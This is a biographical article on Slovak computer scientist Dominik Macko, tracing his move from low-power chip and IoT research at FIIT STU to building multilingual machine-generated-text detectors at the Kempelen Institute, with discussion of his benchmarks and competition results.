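# The career of Dominik Macko, from low-power hardware to detecting machine-generated text

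## Studies and engineering research at the Slovak University of Technology

Dominik Macko is a Slovak computer scientist and a researcher at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT), an independent AI research institute in Bratislava founded in September 2020. He works on detecting machine-generated text, which is text written by a language model rather than a person. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and can then write and classify text. According to his KInIT profile, *Dominik Macko*, he focuses on detectors that work across many languages and on evaluating what LLMs write, for example to measure the models' vulnerabilities.

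Before he worked on detecting machine-generated text, Macko researched how to make chips and small wireless devices use less electricity. He did this research at the Faculty of Informatics and Information Technologies of the Slovak University of Technology in Bratislava (FIIT STU), where he studied from 2006 and later taught.

### Degrees and habilitation

Macko completed his bachelor's degree at FIIT STU between 2006 and 2009, an engineer's degree (the Slovak counterpart of a master's) between 2009 and 2011, and a doctorate in applied informatics between 2011 and 2015. These dates come from the Slovak University of Technology's *Habilitačné konanie*, the public file on his promotion in 2020. He finished the first two degrees magna cum laude, and each time won the dean's prize for his studies and a separate award for his thesis. According to KInIT's profile, he also won the Rector's Award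 for the best doctoral student of 2011/12, his first year of doctoral study.

Macko's first two theses were *VHDL Model Visualization* (2009) and *VHDL Digital Systems Model Visualization* (2011). VHDL is a language for describing circuits as text before they are built, and Macko worked on turning that text into diagrams a designer can check. His third thesis, *Contribution to system-level design and verification of low-power digital systems* (2015), dealt with saving energy at the design stage, the subject he worked on for the next several years. His advisor for it was Pavel Čičák, a professor at the faculty.

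FIIT STU also employed him as a researcher during the last year of his doctorate, from September 2014 to August 2015. He became a lecturer there in September 2015. The only other employer the file lists up to 2020 is the Slovak Centre of Scientific and Technical Information, where he worked as an expert for five months in 2018.

The next step in a Slovak academic career is habilitation, in which a candidate with a doctorate submits and defends a further thesis to become a docent, roughly an associate professor. Macko first applied at FIIT STU, which received his application on 25 October 2019, according to the Slovak University of Technology's *Habilitačné konanie* of that year, the earlier of two files with that title. He withdrew the application on 13 May 2020, and on the same day the university's Faculty of Electrical Engineering and Information Technology received a new one from him.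 The thesis for the new application was on the energy efficiency of systems in the Internet of Things (IoT), networks of small connected devices such as sensors, which often run on batteries. Neither file gives a reason for the change of faculty.

Both files list the same three reviewers, from universities in Žilina, Košice and Brno, and share two of the three committee members. Čičák would have chaired the committee at FIIT STU, but Gabriel Juhás chaired it at the other faculty. Macko gave his habilitation lecture on 28 September 2020 and defended the thesis an hour later. The rector made him a docent from 23 October 2020.

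### Saving power on a chip

A chip uses energy in two ways. It draws static power constantly, even when nothing on it changes. It draws dynamic power when its transistors switch, and most of Macko's methods aim at making parts of the chip switch less, or switch more cheaply. The standard formula for switching power is

P = N × C × V² × f

where N is the activity (how many bits switch), C the capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the frequency.

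Designers care about voltage in particular because power depends on its square. Suppose, as a made-up example, that eight bits switch, with a capacitance of 20 picofarads each, at 1 volt and 100 megahertz. The power is 8 × (20 × 10⁻¹²) × 1² × 10⁸ = 0.016 watts, or 16 milliwatts. Halving the frequency reduces this to 8 milliwatts, and also lowering the voltage to 0.8 volts reduces it to 5.12 milliwatts. But a slower component takes longer to finish its work, so power management means slowing components down, or switching them off, only when this does not hold up the rest of the system.

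To set it up, a designer has to settle several things. First comes the division of the chip into power domains, groups of components that always share the same power state. Next come the states themselves. Macko's scheme has five:

- normal running
- running at a different voltage or frequency
- a hold state, in which the component keeps its power but stops working
- off
- off with its memory retained

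The designer then defines power modes, each of which sets the state of every domain. In a chip with a processor and two memories, one mode might have the processor and the first memory running normally while the second memory is off. Finally, the designer has to specify when the chip switches modes.

Engineers traditionally specify a chip's power management late in the design, at the register-transfer level, where the chip's description already covers how data moves between its registers. The Unified Power Format (UPF) is a standard format for this. Every change at that stage takes time and money, so engineers try few alternatives.

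Macko moved the decisions to the system level, where the chip is still a fairly abstract program in SystemC, a modelling language based on C++. He, Čičák and Katarína Jelemenská, a colleague at the faculty, built a library called PMS (power-management specification), which lets a designer add domains, states and modes directly to the SystemC model. Software then produces the detailed version. The publication list on his staff pages at the Slovak University of Technology includes a method for synthesising power management automatically in 2015, a second version with automatic optimisation in 2016, and PMS2UPF, a tool that translates the abstract specification into UPF, in 2017. Other papers covered checking the specification for errors before synthesis, and one dealt with estimating the overhead of the power-management unit, the extra circuit that does the switching.

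A designer could now change the power management easily, but to find out whether a change saved power, they still had to synthesise the chip and analyse it at the lower levels, which is slow. In *PESL*, Erdelyi, Macko and Jelemenská (2020) tried to determine this at the system level. The paper grew out of the master's research of Jaroslav Erdelyi, who wrote the software, while Macko was responsible for the methodology and the validation.

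PESL reads the SystemC model and a log of every signal change during a simulation. For each change it counts the bits that flipped, so going from 110011 to 100111 counts as 2. It then adjusts the count to the component's power state. In the normal state, the count stays the same. In the hold state, or when the component is off with its memory retained, the count becomes zero. If a component loses its memory when switched off, PESL adds the flips needed to reach all zeros and the flips needed to leave them. In the state with altered voltage or frequency, PESL multiplies the count by the average of the voltage ratio and the frequency ratio. With the invented numbers above, that average is (0.8 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.65, so a count of 2 becomes 1.3.

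The averaging is the least convincing step. Erdelyi and colleagues justify it only by noting that both quantities affect dynamic power. Under the formula, the slowed component uses 0.32 of its original power, about half of what the coefficient suggests. The energy per flip depends only on the voltage and comes to 0.64, which almost equals the coefficient, but only by coincidence with these particular numbers.

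To test PESL, they modelled a small system (a processor, two memories and a memory manager) with and without power management, and compared PESL with Power Compiler, a commercial tool that works on the detailed VHDL description. Since PESL gives only relative values, they compared ratios. Power Compiler estimated that the processor used 1.28 times as much switching power without power management as with it, while PESL gave a ratio of 1.0533. They reported this as an inaccuracy of 17.71%, but the gap looks wider when expressed as savings, because power management cut consumption by about 22% according to Power Compiler and by about 5% according to PESL. The older bit-counting method, which Macko had published with another student in 2017, ignores power management and would have found no saving, so PESL is an improvement, but a small one in this test. According to the paper, the advantage would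 grow for sensors, which can be inactive for 99% of their lives.

PESL is more useful for ranking designs. In a second experiment, the team compared four power-management designs for the same system, and PESL ranked them sensibly, with lower scores for those that kept idle components active. Two designs tied for first place, one that switched idle components off and one that only held them. PESL doesn't distinguish between these because it leaves out static power, which a held component still draws. As long as the modes switch at the same moments, a designer can use one simulation to compare every alternative in seconds instead of hours.

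### Keeping sensors from talking over each other

By the time PESL appeared, Macko's research had spread from the chip to the whole device. His page at the Slovak University of Technology lists nine projects between 2012 and 2019. Those on low-power hardware end by 2016, and the later ones are about computer networks and wireless monitoring of stress. A battery-powered sensor also has to run a radio, which can waste energy in ways that chip design can't fix.

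Collisions are one problem in long-range, low-power networks, where many cheap devices send short messages to a distant gateway over a shared, licence-free radio band. In the simplest arrangement, each device transmits whenever it has something to send, without checking whether another is already transmitting. If two messages overlap, the gateway may lose both, and the devices spend energy sending them again. Repeats also use up the limited transmission time that the band's rules allow. Valach (2023), in *Increasing the Internet of Things Efficiency*, a doctoral thesis on which Macko was the consultant, gives the usual limit as 1% of each hour, or 36 seconds.

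Suppose 100 devices share a single channel, and each sends 20 one-second messages an hour at random moments. The messages total only 2,000 seconds out of the hour's 3,600, yet roughly two in three will overlap with another. If the devices took turns, all of the messages would fit.

In *A New Planning-Based Collision-Prevention Mechanism in Long-Range IoT Networks*, Pullmann and Macko (2019) had devices take turns sending data. Most sensor traffic is periodic, so the gateway can plan it in advance by reserving time slots for particular devices. Devices can still send unexpected messages, such as alarms, outside the plan. The protocol needs five functions: reserving a slot, revoking it, sending data, synchronizing clocks and passing on settings.

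Alqurashi, Bouabdallah and Khairullah (2023) review such methods in *SCAP SigFox*. They credit the protocol with fewer collisions and retransmissions, without quantifying either, but object that devices still share some slots. They also criticize central planning in this kind of network more broadly, because the gateway must obey the transmission limit too, so it can take very long to send a new plan to thousands of devices. Their own protocol lets each device work out its slot and channel by itself.

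Valach's thesis took the same approach, with each device learning from experience which frequency and which spreading factor (a setting that trades speed for range) got its messages through. In trials with ten physical devices, far fewer than in a crowded city network, a learning method called Thompson sampling was the most reliable and the most economical of those he compared. The 2019 timetable seems a good fit for a stable set of sensors that transmit regularly, and a weaker one for networks in which devices move about or come and go.

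Macko's other IoT papers address different kinds of waste. In *EEMIP*, Gočal and Macko (2019) had devices using ZigBee, a wireless standard for low-power devices, send important data more often than unimportant data. When traffic is heavy, the coordinating device also handles the important messages first. In their simulations, this used energy more efficiently than a standard ZigBee mode. With Peter Kaňuch, another student, Macko worked on reducing the energy a sensor uses to set up a secure connection.

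### Teaching, students and the record in 2020

Pullmann, Gočal, Kaňuch, Erdelyi and Miroslav Siro, first author of the PMS2UPF paper, were all Macko's master's students. Much of the research was done with students he supervised. By October 2019 he had supervised 23 completed theses (11 bachelor's and 12 master's), 13 of which had led to a conference or journal publication. KInIT now puts the total at more than 30 students. It also credits him with co-supervising two doctorates at the faculty, Kaňuch's (2022) and Valach's (2023).

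His own teaching was mostly practical classes. The 2019 file lists nine courses, starting in 2010/11, when he was still a master's student. The early ones covered describing and designing digital circuits. From 2014 he mostly taught computer networks, including switching and routing in IP networks, which he taught every year until 2018/19. He was also the guarantor of the faculty's Information Security programme, the academic responsible for its quality, and sat on the faculty's Scientific Board. From 2016 he was executive editor of a journal of the Slovak chapter of the ACM, the international computing society.

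The 2020 file lists 46 publications and 45 citations. Thirty-three of the publications are conference papers, 24 of them from conferences abroad, and eight are articles in foreign journals covered by the main citation databases. The file from seven months earlier lists 45 publications and 37 citations, and all eight new citations came from indexed publications abroad. About one citation per publication is modest, even in a narrow field. With totals this small, individual papers matter. A 2013 conference paper with Jelemenská on managing power at the system level accounts for six of the 37 citations in the earlier file. Some of the six came from colleagues in Bratislava, but one came from a 2017 journal article by Qamar and colleagues, who were also working on generating power specifications automatically.

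## The move to the Kempelen Institute and the people he works with

In 2020, while Macko was finishing his habilitation, 26 academics at FIIT STU announced they would leave over a dispute with the dean. The Kempelen Institute (KInIT) opened in Bratislava that autumn, led by a professor the dean had dismissed.

### The dispute at the faculty

The dean, Ivan Kotuliak, dismissed his predecessor, Mária Bieliková, on 9 January 2020. After protests and a petition, he offered to take her back. She refused, and The Slovak Spectator (2020) quoted her as saying that "the faculty has a problem with democracy". By the end of January, 31 employees were demanding Kotuliak's resignation and threatening to strike when the summer semester began on 17 February. Some of them began a strike, which the coronavirus pandemic interrupted.

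On 23 June, the 26 academics told students in an open letter that they would leave as of September. According to The Slovak Spectator, the group included most of the faculty's lecturers and professors, and they accused their opponent of "persistently not playing fair". On 13 July, Kotuliak survived a vote in the university's academic senate on whether to remove him. The rector had argued for his removal mainly on the grounds of Bieliková's dismissal and the hiring of new staff.

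FIIT STU (2020) published Kotuliak's side the same day. He argued that the motion had no proper legal basis, because he had taken lawful steps to correct a problem he hadn't caused. The faculty said that a dean can both dismiss and hire people, and that a law firm had found beforehand that the grounds for dismissing Bieliková were lawful. It didn't specify those grounds in the statement. It added that both candidates for dean had promised new hires, and that Bieliková had herself hired six people while the faculty's senate wasn't functioning.

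Kotuliak also denied that the faculty was falling apart. Of 29 employees whose fixed-term contracts ended on 30 June, 14 had agreed to extensions and 15 had left. He said the faculty had chosen not to keep six full-time employees and seven people had chosen to leave, which leaves two of the 15 unexplained. He said that even if everyone who had talked of leaving did so, the faculty would have about as many teachers and researchers as in January 2019.

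These figures are compatible with the critics' 26, which counts everyone who planned to leave, whatever their contracts. But headcounts don't measure seniority. Dragu, in *FIIT STU Dean survives no-confidence motion*, reported that the 26 included two-thirds of all professors, along with senior lecturers and several programme guarantors. The faculty acknowledged that it had two years to replace the guarantors of two programmes, a master's in intelligent software systems and a doctorate in intelligent information systems. Kotuliak kept the job for years, and Valach's 2023 thesis abstract lists him as dean.

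There is no evidence that Macko was one of the 26, or that the dispute was his reason for moving. The faculty listed Information Security, whose guarantor he had been, among the programmes whose accreditation was safe. If he still held that role in July, the faculty probably wasn't expecting him to leave that summer.

### A new institute

KInIT was established on 9 September 2020 and began work on 1 October. Bieliková, its director general, describes the institute in its annual report for 2021 as a bridge between academic research and business, and doesn't mention the dispute. Some of her colleagues from the university joined her. One was Róbert Móro, who had been in her research group there and was an assistant professor until 2020, according to KInIT's *Róbert Móro* (2021).

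The institute was small, averaging the equivalent of about 21 full-time researchers and engineers, five operations staff and between two and three managers in 2021. That September, seven doctoral students, chosen from 61 applicants, started in a programme run with Brno University of Technology.

The institute cost €1.4 million to run in 2021, counting offices, legal services and computing that supporters provided free or at a discount. Staff accounted for 78% of the costs. Donations made up almost 94.5% of income and research for companies another 4.9%. Twelve of the 14 supporters were private companies, and the others were a ministry and an individual donor. Bieliková wrote that the private sector had never before directly supported basic research in Slovakia on this scale.

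KInIT calls itself independent, but it is more independent of the universities than of its donors. Four of the seven trustees on its *About us* page come from ESET, Tatra banka, Innovatrics and Softec, companies that Bieliková thanked as supporters in 2021. She expected grants and industry contracts to provide a larger share of its funding from 2022 onward.

### When Macko moved

KInIT doesn't give a start date for Macko. His 2020 habilitation file still lists him at FIIT STU, and he can't have worked at KInIT before it opened on 1 October 2020. He had probably joined by October 2021, because his portrait on an older KInIT profile is in a web folder for that month. KInIT launched a new website in 2021, though, so someone may have uploaded the picture long after he started.

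The page numbers on KInIT's website may point to an earlier date. Macko's profile is numbered between Móro's profile, dated 16 February 2021, and *Security week 1* (2021), a news roundup from 24 February. If the numbers follow the order in which staff created the pages, Macko had a profile within five months of the institute's opening.

KInIT lists Groma and Macko (2021), *Simplified introduction of power intent into a register-transfer level model*, among its own publications. The paper is about adding power management to a chip design. Matej Groma had been Macko's master's student at the faculty until 2020. Macko was also on the team for a pilot project that KInIT began with the company VNET in 2021.

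However, two faculty documents give Macko's address as FIIT STU: Kaňuch (2022) in July 2022 and Valach in 2023. He may have kept a part-time position there, or the faculty may just have used its own address for a supervisor of its doctoral students. Supervision alone doesn't show where he worked, because KInIT staff supervised more than 70 bachelor's and master's theses at the university in 2021.

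Macko therefore most likely moved between October 2020 and October 2021, and perhaps before the end of February 2021. He doesn't seem to have been one of the founders. KInIT (2025) interviewed seven people who "stood at the very beginning" of the institute, including Bieliková and Jakub Šimko, and he isn't among them.

### From network traffic to text

Macko switched to language models some time after he joined KInIT. An older, undated KInIT profile lists energy efficiency and security in the Internet of Things first, then anomaly and intrusion detection in computer networks. Detecting machine-generated text comes last, as something he has worked on "recently". The current profile lists his work on text first and describes the Internet of Things as an earlier interest.

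The network research came between the two. VNET wanted to recognise attacks on its network, and KInIT's *VNET* page describes two methods. One looks for the signatures of known attacks, which misses new kinds. The other learns what normal traffic looks like and flags deviations. Macko and his colleagues first reviewed the existing methods and recommended datasets for testing them. In a second project, KInIT combined the two approaches, using one module to filter out known attacks and another to look for anomalies.

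In *Assessing the Impact of a Supervised Classification Filter* (2023), Macko, Goldschmidt and colleagues studied what such a filter contributes. The filter is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new items into categories. It works on flows, statistical summaries of connections, so it doesn't need to read the messages. All four authors listed KInIT as their affiliation, and Patrik Goldschmidt also listed Brno University of Technology.

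The paper appeared in October 2023, the same month as Macko's first benchmark for detecting machine-generated text. (A benchmark is a fixed dataset and scoring method for comparing systems on the same task.) His publications change subject abruptly at this point. The bibliography dblp lists only two of his papers from the start of 2021 to September 2023, the one with Groma and one with Kaňuch on secure connections for small devices. In October and November 2023 he and his co-authors released five, four of them about text from language models. dblp also credits him with research on Android malware from 2022, but that work is by a namesake, as Masaryk University's *Bc. Dominik Macko* page shows.

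None of this explains why he changed subject, and the skills he brought with him have to be inferred. Of his earlier work, intrusion detection seems closest to detecting machine-generated text. A classifier trained on known attacks may miss a new one, just as a detector trained on the output of known language models may miss text from a new model. Designers of both also have to limit false alarms, such as blocking harmless traffic or labelling a person's writing as machine-generated. His engineering research probably helped too, since much of it consisted of building software tools and checking their results against a reference, as with PESL and Power Compiler.

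He had much less background in language, but his new colleagues had it. In 2021, KInIT and the company Gerulata Technologies released SlovakBERT, which KInIT describes as the first large public neural model of Slovak. That year KInIT researchers also won a best-paper award at RecSys, a conference on recommender systems, for an audit of misinformation in YouTube's recommendations. Móro, Šimko, Bieliková and Ivan Srba were among its authors, and all four later wrote papers with Macko.

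### Position, totals and students

Macko's title is "Senior researcher" on the older profile and "Researcher" on the current one. This probably reflects new job titles across the institute rather than a demotion, since Móro's title changed in the same way. The older profile is undated, but it mentions text detection, so it is unlikely to be from much earlier than 2023.

KInIT now credits him with more than 50 publications and more than 700 citations on Google Scholar. His 2020 habilitation file listed 46 publications and 45 citations. The citation counts aren't directly comparable, because Google Scholar includes preprints and other documents that stricter databases leave out, but a difference this large suggests that people cite his recent work far more than his engineering papers.

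His supervision has changed as well. The last master's theses on his list, from 2022, are about the energy consumption of blockchains. Since then he has mostly supervised interns at KInIT, and all four whom the profile names worked on language models:

- Michal Spiegel (2023–2024) built a framework for comparing detectors.
- Aneta Žugecová (2024–2025) tested whether language models would write disinformation aimed at particular readers.
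- Samuel Budai (2025) studied how well models personalise text in different languages.
- Andrew Pulver (2025) studied how well they adapt it to different online platforms.

The first two projects led to conference papers with the intern as first author, much as his master's students' theses had at the faculty. Since 2025 he and Šimko have also co-supervised a doctoral student, Adam Škurla, who is working on how to measure the quality of text generated by language models.

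### Collaborators

The ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, has ten papers by Macko from 2023 to 2026. He wrote all of them with others, mostly from KInIT.

| Collaborator | Current role at KInIT | Papers with Macko (of ten) |
|---|---|---|
| Róbert Móro | Researcher | 7 |
| Ivan Srba | Researcher | 7 |
| Mária Bieliková | Director general | 3 |
| Jakub Kopál | Research engineer | 3 |
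| Jakub Šimko | Lead, researcher and trustee | 2 |
| Michal Spiegel | Volunteer | 2 |

Móro and Srba are his closest collaborators, and they worked on the same seven papers. Móro took his doctorate in 2017 and studied how software can model its users and adapt to them before turning to misinformation. Srba was first author on a longer 2023 study of YouTube's recommendations, and his co-authors included Móro, Šimko and Bieliková. Both men therefore knew a good deal about online misinformation before they began working with Macko on identifying who or what wrote a text.

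Bieliková and Šimko co-wrote the first multilingual benchmark with Macko in 2023 and a study of how to disguise machine-generated text in 2024. Bieliková also co-wrote a study of disinformation written by language models. Neither appears on Macko's 2025 or 2026 papers in the archive. Kopál appears on a benchmark for social media, the disinformation study that Žugecová led, and a benchmark for Central European languages that he and Macko wrote alone, all from those years. Spiegel was the first author of both his papers with Macko, one on his framework and the other on a system they entered in a research competition.

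The main partners outside KInIT are Dongwon Lee and researchers who publish with him. Lee co-wrote three of the ten papers and a 2025 preprint on how much machine-generated text turns up in disinformation. Adaku Uchendu co-wrote all four, and Jason Lucas co-wrote three of them. One of the four, a 2024 study of whether a text keeps its original author after repeated paraphrasing, lists Nafis Irtiza Tripto first and Lee last, a place that usually goes to the senior researcher.

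More recently, Macko, Móro and Srba worked with Lucio La Cava and Andrea Tagarelli on a 2026 paper about identifying which language model wrote a text, covering 18 languages.

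## His research on detecting machine-generated text

Since 2023, Macko has mostly built and compared detectors, programs that estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Statistical detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Fine-tuned detectors are language models trained further on labelled examples. The fine-tuned detectors score far higher in his tests, but they lose much of that lead on text that differs from their training data. In much of his later work, he tries to reduce this loss.

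### How detectors work

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. After "she poured a cup of", it might give "tea" 0.3 and "gravel" 0.00001. A statistical detector uses a language model to measure how probable each word in a text was. Machine-generated text tends to contain more of the likely words, so a very predictable text probably came from a machine. Some statistical detectors use the probabilities themselves, others use each word's rank among the model's predictions, and one called Binoculars compares the predictions of two related models. Statistical detectors need little or no training, but someone still has to choose how predictable a text must be to count as machine-generated.

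Macko and his colleagues train a fine-tuned detector in roughly these steps:

1. Collect texts by people, such as news articles, and have language models write matching ones, for example from the same headlines.
2. Set some texts aside for testing. All the versions of one headline stay together, so that no test headline turns up in training.
3. Take an existing language model and give it a new output, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that a machine wrote the text.
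4. Run labelled texts through the model, measure how far its estimates are from the right answers, and adjust its internal numbers to reduce the error. Repeat this many times.
5. Check the model at intervals on separate validation texts, and keep the version that does best.
6. Choose a threshold, often 0.5, above which a text counts as machine-generated, and score the detector on the test texts.

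With larger models, they save memory by compressing the original model and training only a small set of added numbers.

The usual score is macro F1. For each class (human or machine), precision is the share of texts with that label that really belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class that gets the right label. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

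Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a small class counts as much as a large one. Macko, Moro and colleagues (2023) chose it for *MULTITuDE* because about 89% of the test texts are machine-generated. Three statistical detectors labelled every text as machine-generated, so they were right 89% of the time. For the machine class, their precision was 0.89 and their recall was 1, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.89 × 1 / 1.89 = 0.94. For the human class, their F1 was 0 because they found no human texts, so their macro F1 was only 0.47.

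Several of the later papers also use AUC ROC, a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine-generated text a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### MULTITuDE and the problem with English

MULTITuDE, the 2023 benchmark, has 74,081 news texts in 11 languages. People wrote 7,992 of them, and eight language models wrote the rest. Only English, Spanish and Russian have training texts, so researchers can measure how well a detector works in the other eight. The team trained 315 detectors, using seven base models and different combinations of training data.

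The best detector, built on a fairly small multilingual model called mDeBERTa, reached a macro F1 of 0.848. It missed only 3.5% of the machine-generated texts but labelled 26% of the human texts as machine-generated. Macko and colleagues concluded that such detectors weren't reliable enough to use, although a browser tool described in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) has since adopted a classifier from this research. GPTZero, a commercial detector, flagged only about 2% of the human texts but missed 94% of the machine-generated ones.

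The statistical detectors all scored below 0.49, but they are probably better than those scores suggest. Several labelled nearly everything as machine-generated, partly because of how the testing software turned their scores into labels. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) presents a newer statistical detector that compares a text's predictability with that of a shuffled version. On MULTITuDE data in 18 languages, it missed an average of 8.7% of machine-generated texts and flagged almost no human ones. Older statistical detectors did much worse in the same test.

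The next table shows how well fine-tuned detectors with multilingual base models transferred between languages, measured by average macro F1. Each detector was trained and tested on text from a single language model, which is easier than handling text from all eight.

| Training language | English | German | Portuguese | Ukrainian | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
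| Spanish | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Russian | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Detectors transferred best to related languages, such as from Russian to Ukrainian. English was a poor training language, though. Even for German, a close relative of English, training on Spanish worked better. Tripling the amount of English training text raised the Arabic score only from 0.54 to 0.56, so the advantage of training on three languages comes mainly from the variety.

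Transfer between language models followed a similar pattern. OpenAI's three models formed one group with Alpaca and Vicuna, which were trained on output from OpenAI models, and three models from Meta formed another. Detectors that did well on one group tended to do worse on the other. All eight models date from 2022 or 2023, so the exact scores are now mostly of historical interest.

### Social media and Central Europe

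Social media posts are short and full of slang and mistakes, unlike news articles, which are long and carefully edited. Macko, Kopal and colleagues (2024) built *MultiSocial*, a benchmark of such posts, and their paper appeared at a conference in 2025. The benchmark has 472,097 texts in 22 languages from Telegram, Twitter, Gab, Discord and WhatsApp. People wrote about 58,000 of them, and seven language models each produced a counterpart to every human-written post by paraphrasing it three times in a row.

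The best detector, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, had an AUC ROC of 0.977. With a threshold chosen to flag 5% of human posts, its macro F1 was 0.870. The statistical detectors had an AUC ROC of only 0.72 to 0.75. Detectors that other researchers had trained on different data scored at most 0.76, and one from OpenAI scored 0.35, worse than chance. These last results suggest that detectors work poorly on unfamiliar kinds of data, but the languages, kinds of text and language models all differed, so it is unclear which difference lowered the scores.

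*Increasing the Robustness of the Fine-tuned Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Macko, Moro and Srba, 2025) reports results for a detector that was trained on news, but no social-media posts, in four of the languages. It scored 0.97 for Slovak, the same as its overall score, but 0.94 for Slovenian, 0.92 for Irish and 0.87 for Scottish Gaelic.

Macko and Kopál then turned to the languages of their own region. *CEAID* (Macko and Kopal, 2025) combines Croatian, Czech, German, Hungarian, Polish, Slovak and Slovenian news and social-media texts from the earlier benchmarks. The benchmark, formally published in 2026, includes text from eight language models. The pair trained detectors on all 31 possible combinations of the first five languages, keeping the total amount of training text the same so that no combination could perform better just because it had more data.

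Training on all five languages gave the highest average AUC ROC, 0.967, and training on Croatian alone gave the lowest, 0.933. All five single-language versions ranked in the bottom ten. However, only about a third of the differences between combinations were statistically significant, so the exact ranking means little. The detectors also worked well on the two languages left out of training, where the best combinations reached 0.973 for Slovak and 0.953 for Slovenian. Detectors trained only on Croatian had their worst result, 0.859, on closely related Slovenian, so similarity between languages mattered less than one might expect. The same eight models wrote the training and test texts, so these scores don't measure how well the detectors work on text from new models.

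CEAID uses IMGTB, the framework from Spiegel's internship at KInIT, to run the ready-made detectors. Researchers can add a new detector or dataset to IMGTB and compare statistical and fine-tuned detectors under the same conditions. Without a shared framework, scores are hard to compare because new methods appear every month, often with slightly different ways of measuring success.

### Competition systems

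Macko has also tested his detectors in shared tasks, research competitions in which organisers rank teams' solutions to the same problem on hidden test data. Spiegel and Macko (2024) describe their entry in a multilingual contest in *KInIT at SemEval-2024 Task 8*. The entry used two fine-tuned models, Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B, and three statistical measures. It combined the results of the three measures by voting, then counted the outcome as one vote alongside those of the two models.

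Each language had its own threshold. Suppose English texts by people rarely score above 0.5 on a detector, while German texts by people often reach 0.8. A threshold of 0.6 might suit English but would produce many false alarms in German, where 0.85 might work better. With these thresholds, a text scoring 0.7 would count as machine-generated in English and as human-written in German. The MultiSocial results point to the same problem. One statistical detector had an AUC ROC of 0.94 in Hungarian and 0.93 in Czech, but only 0.75 with all languages pooled, probably because its scores mean different things in different languages.

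KInIT came third in the organisers' final table, published in *SemEval-2024 Task 8* by Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2024). Its accuracy was 95.00%, against 95.99% for the winner and 95.85% for the runner-up. Macko's KInIT profile also lists third place, but Spiegel and Macko reported finishing fourth. The system did best on Italian, which was missing from the training data. In the English-only track, KInIT came 77th with 72.71%, well below the organisers' baseline of 88.47%. It caught 98% of the machine-generated texts in that track, but about a third of the texts it flagged were written by people.

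The results don't fully support separate thresholds, either. After the deadline, Spiegel and Macko found that a version of Mistral-7B would have won with 96.75% if they had flagged only texts with a score of 1.0 in every language. With a separate threshold for each language, the same model reached 92.68%. By then they knew the right answers, and they warned that the result might be a coincidence.

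In 2025, Macko entered a simpler system, mdok (short for "machine detector of KInIT"), in two contests at PAN, a series of text-analysis competitions. It came first in both. In the first contest, entrants had to determine whether a person or a machine had written each text. Macko fine-tuned the Qwen3-14B model on the organisers' training and validation texts, after altering a small portion of them to make the detector more robust (Macko, 2025, *mdok of KInIT*). He chose the best version using a separate set of 2,000 texts in seven languages, with machine-generated texts from about 75 models.

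The final leaderboard in PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* (2025) gives mdok an average of 0.989 across five measures. The detector flagged 0.6% of human texts and missed 1.8% of machine-generated ones. But the contest's texts may have been unusually easy to tell apart, because a simple word-counting baseline scored 0.978 on the validation texts. On the 2,000 more varied texts, mdok averaged only 0.70, and even that may be too high, since Macko had used those texts to choose the version of mdok.

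The other contest had six classes for different mixtures of human and machine writing, such as a person's text that a machine had polished or a machine's text that a person had edited. The rules didn't allow extra training data, so Macko used only the organisers' texts, with the smaller Qwen3-4B as the base. On average, mdok recognised 64.46% of the texts in each class, compared with 61.72% for the runner-up. Its macro F1 was 0.65, while *Overview of the 'Voight-Kampff' Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff et al., 2025) reports 0.48 for the best baseline. Mdok clearly won a difficult contest, but it still mislabelled about a quarter of all the texts.

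The approach worked less well on computer code. *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026) adapted mdok to recognise machine-generated programs, and placed 10th of 81, 13th of 34 and 5th of 32 in the three unofficial rankings. The threshold of 1.0 helped again, raising the macro F1 of the main detector for distinguishing human and machine code from 0.48 to 0.70. The 2024 result therefore looks less like a coincidence, but these detectors also seem to give far too many human texts high scores.

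### Naming the model

*Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (La Cava, Macko and colleagues, 2025; formally published in 2026) examines how to identify which language model wrote a text. It uses news articles in 18 languages from a larger version of MULTITuDE. Each text belongs to one of eight classes, one for each of seven language models and one for human writers, so random guessing would give a macro F1 of 0.125.

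When trained in all 18 languages, mdok scored 0.93. The same base model with ordinary fine-tuning got the same score, so Macko's special training made no overall difference here. A combination of nine statistical measures scored only 0.45. Those measures are designed to tell human text from machine text, and may not capture how machines differ from each other.

Transfer to other languages was much weaker. When mdok was trained only on English, its score across the 18 languages fell to 0.36. It was 0.52 with Spanish, 0.68 with Russian and 0.72 with a mixture of all three, even though the mixture was no larger than the single-language sets. La Cava and colleagues suggest that Russian works better because its many word endings lead the detector to learn deeper patterns. These results support the 2023 finding that English is a poor default training language.

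Human-written text was among the easiest to identify, while Llama 2 and Vicuna were hard to tell apart, probably because Vicuna is a further-trained Llama. The detectors have to choose one of the eight classes, so they will always give the wrong answer for text from a language model outside those classes. This limits the method's practical usefulness because new models appear constantly.

### Training for unfamiliar text

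In 2024, Macko and colleagues at KInIT and elsewhere found that altered text can evade detectors in all 11 languages they tested. In the 2025 robustness paper, he and his colleagues tried to make detectors work better on altered and unfamiliar text. They combined news and social-media posts, added more human texts to balance the classes, and included altered machine-generated texts. The final training set covered 44 languages, with 427,195 human texts and 554,216 machine-generated texts from 16 language models. They chose the best version of each detector using 2,000 texts from datasets not used for training.

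They first compared two detectors built on mDeBERTa, one with the new training and one without. On familiar social-media posts, the new training lowered AUC ROC slightly, from 0.975 to 0.954. It raised the score from 0.55, barely above chance, to 0.67 on MIX, a collection of about 200,000 mostly unfamiliar texts, and from 0.83 to 0.87 on the SemEval-2024 test texts.

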